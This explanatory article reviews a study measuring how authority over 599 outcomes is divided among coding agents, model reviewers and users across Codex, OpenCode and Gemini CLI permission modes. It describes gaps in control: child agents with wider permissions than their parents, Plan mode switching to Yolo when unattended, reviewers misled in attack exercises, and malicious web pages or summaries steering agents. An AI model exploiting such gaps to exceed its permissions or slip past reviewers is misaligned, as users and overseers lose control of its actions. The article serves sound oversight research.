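The two unreachable outcomes are changing a password and switching to another user group, both within a session that is already open. An approval lets Codex start a new process outside the sandbox but does not loosen the restrictions on one that is already running.

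The counts are the same in Auto, where the Guardian takes the user's place. Full Access adds only two outcomes, for a total of 599, but it raises the share that the assistant can produce alone from 53 to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that Full Access concentrates authority rather than expanding it.

That conclusion depends on how they count approvals. They wanted to know what each configuration makes possible, so they supplied the approvals themselves and counted an outcome that needs approval as reachable even if no sensible user would approve it. For a user who would refuse to let Codex delete a folder of family photographs, Full Access does add that deletion to what Codex can bring about.

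The Guardian can also do more than review, although its permission profile is "read-only". It can produce 134 outcomes without the assistant. Of these, 104 are reads, but most of the other 30 change something, such as the settings of an open terminal. The profile restricts file writes, but an agent can change much else in a running system.

### Two Plan modes with very different effects

The table covers all 13 configurations. "Reviewed" means the user has turned on Gemini CLI's optional model reviewer, which is based on Tsai and Bagdasarian's Conseca.

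| Configuration | One principal | Two | Three | Unreachable | Authority separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask and Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build and OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.692 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 |
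| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 |
| Gemini Default, reviewed | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, reviewed | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.672 |
| Gemini Yolo, reviewed | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.993 |
| Gemini Plan, reviewed | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.947 |

*Number of outcomes, out of 599, by how many principals must take part.*

Agents can reach the same 537 outcomes in OpenCode's Plan and Build modes, and a single agent can produce all of them. OpenCode's *Permissions* makes the reason fairly clear. Every agent starts with a policy that allows almost everything. Plan mode then forbids edits outside a folder for plans, but it does not forbid shell commands. An agent in Plan mode can also start a Build child agent, which has the editing tool that its parent lacks.

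According to the same documentation, a custom sub-agent uses its own permissions, "not a subset of its parent's permissions". A restricted parent can therefore have a less restricted child, which is the opposite of attenuation. Users can add a rule that requires approval for shell commands or blocks certain ones. Chen and colleagues tested the default settings, so their result doesn't show how well a carefully configured OpenCode would do.

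Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell altogether, which cuts the number of outcomes the agent can reach from 552 to 76. A single shell gives an agent access to file utilities, databases, network programs and most other software on the machine, so the number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of its authority. Of the 76 remaining outcomes, 69 are reads and the other seven need the user to take part, so Plan mode comes close to a write quarantine for an agent that should only investigate.

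Plan mode is much more restrictive than Default, but its authority separation is lower, 1.092 against 1.857, because the average no longer includes most of the outcomes that would have needed the user's approval. A comparison based on that figure alone would rank Plan as one of the riskier modes.

When Gemini CLI runs in a script with nobody present, Plan mode is more like a first phase of the work than a limit on it. According to Gemini CLI's *Plan Mode*, the software in that case automatically approves the agent's request to leave Plan mode and switches to Yolo mode, where the agent can do nearly everything without asking. Chen and colleagues tested only interactive sessions, so the 76 applies only to an agent that is planning with a user present.

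Users can also weaken the mode by accident. An approval given in Default doesn't carry over into Plan, but Gemini CLI treats an approval given in Plan as a sign of general trust and applies it in every mode. Plan also permits read-only tools from outside suppliers. If the software relies on the suppliers' own labels to identify these tools, one wrongly labelled read-only could write.

Chen and colleagues did not test Claude Code, whose Plan mode seems to fall between the other two. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says Plan mode allows reads and, where the automatic classifier is available, any command the classifier approves. By the logic of AuthorityLens, many outcomes would stay reachable but need a second principal, although nobody has published the counts.

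### Another holder or a second signature

Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways an added agent can affect authority over an outcome, such as issuing a refund. Replication adds another principal that can produce the outcome independently. Separation adds one whose agreement is necessary, which bookkeepers call separation of duty.

| Who can issue the refund | Principals required | Scores |
|---|---|---|
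| The Payer | 1 | Payer 1 |
| The Payer, or a second Payer acting alone | 1 | 1 each |
| The Payer, but only with a reviewer's approval | 2 | 1/2 each |

Each score measures what a principal can do, not its share of a fixed total, so the scores do not have to add up to 1. Adding a second Payer does not lower the first Payer's score, but requiring a reviewer does, because the first Payer can no longer act without the reviewer.

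Child agents in these products mostly have the same authority as their parents. In Codex, a child inherits its parent's permissions and approval settings, so in Ask mode each child scores 0.764, the same as the main assistant. OpenCode's Explore agent, whose job is to look through code, can produce all 537 outcomes that its parent can. Gemini CLI's child agents vary more. The Generalist matches the main assistant in every mode with a shell, the Investigator can produce only 69 outcomes, all of them reads, and the help agent can produce none.

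Replicating an agent changes neither system authority nor average participation. But in a Codex session with twenty child agents, any of the 21 agents could delete the project's files on its own, and a malicious web page has to mislead only one of them.

Switching on Gemini CLI's model reviewer in Yolo mode has the opposite effect. The assistant's score falls from 0.916 to 0.468, and the reviewer's is 0.450. The number of reachable outcomes stays at 552, but all except 11 now need at least two principals. Those 11 finish before the software reaches the review step.

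A reviewer adds separation only if every route to the outcome requires its approval. If the refund team required a reviewer's approval for the Payer but let a batch agent issue the same refunds without approval, the number of principals required would still be one. The reviewer would score 1/2 for refunds even though the batch agent could issue them without it, so a principal's score doesn't show that it is indispensable.

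### How much is a reviewer worth?

AuthorityLens counts every required reviewer as one full principal, regardless of how careful it is. Evidence on the reviewer in Codex's Auto mode comes from OpenAI, which built it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, so the reviewer did not see them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue.

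Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases to measure how well the reviewer catches dangerous actions. The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of actions in which an overeager agent sent data where it shouldn't, weakened security or did something irreversible. It refused 99.3 percent of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection. When they included other kinds, such as deletions and tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2 percent, though they considered most of the extra misses minor. In separate attack exercises, people and automated tools found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

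AuthorityLens counts a user who approves everything the same as a reviewer that stops nine dangerous actions out of ten, and Codex Ask and Codex Auto get identical results on both system-wide measures. Anthropic's tests on its own product suggest that two configurations with the same separation can differ greatly in safety, since a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing a March 2026 figure from Anthropic that users approve 93 percent of permission requests.

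A reviewer's independence from the assistant matters as well as its care. If every text that misleads the assistant also misleads the reviewer, the reviewer adds nothing, but AuthorityLens still records two principals. The reviewer that shared the first agent's memory in Shen and colleagues' experiment came close to this.

### Which outcomes are on the list?

The results also depend on which outcomes Chen and colleagues chose, and another team would have chosen differently. The 599 outcomes include 146 about files and their contents, 57 about identity and access, and 62 about business applications and records. If the list had contained twice as many outcomes that need approval in Codex's Ask mode, authority separation would have been (318 + 2 × 558) / 876 = 1.64 instead of 1.47, with no change to Codex.

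Every outcome has the same weight, so printing a file's lines in reverse order counts as much as reading the file that holds a project's passwords. In the refund team's list, a $40 refund counts as much as redirecting all of the company's income. Chen and colleagues call equal weighting a convention and allow other weights, but somebody has to choose them. This objection doesn't apply to the finding about OpenCode, because Plan and Build agree on every outcome and no set of weights could separate them. Gemini CLI's fall from 552 to 76 is more open to it, since the drop would have been much smaller on a list made up mostly of reads.

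The measures also do not account for how likely an outcome is. An agent in Full Access could produce all 599 outcomes, but a good model may never attempt the destructive ones, so the scores are not rates of harm. Leaving out likelihood is reasonable for a measure of authority, which should still hold when the model has read something malicious.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated each outcome in a controlled environment, so the outcomes they count as reachable are well supported. Showing that an agent *cannot* bring about an outcome is harder, because the researchers may have missed a route to it. System authority could therefore be higher than they report, and the number of principals required could be lower. The products also change. Chen and colleagues examined versions from August 2026, and by then Antigravity CLI had already replaced Gemini CLI for unpaid users and Google One subscribers.

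For multi-agent systems, AuthorityLens's most serious omission is persuasion. It counts a principal only if its own action or approval is necessary for the outcome. If the Payer can issue a refund alone, the Reader scores zero for refunds, even though a sentence in the Reader's summary can lead the Payer to issue one. Similarly, a parent agent's score doesn't include the actions of a child agent that it starts and instructs. To learn who can cause an action, and not only who can carry it out, a company also has to trace whose text reaches the Payer, as the path rules of Ji and colleagues do.
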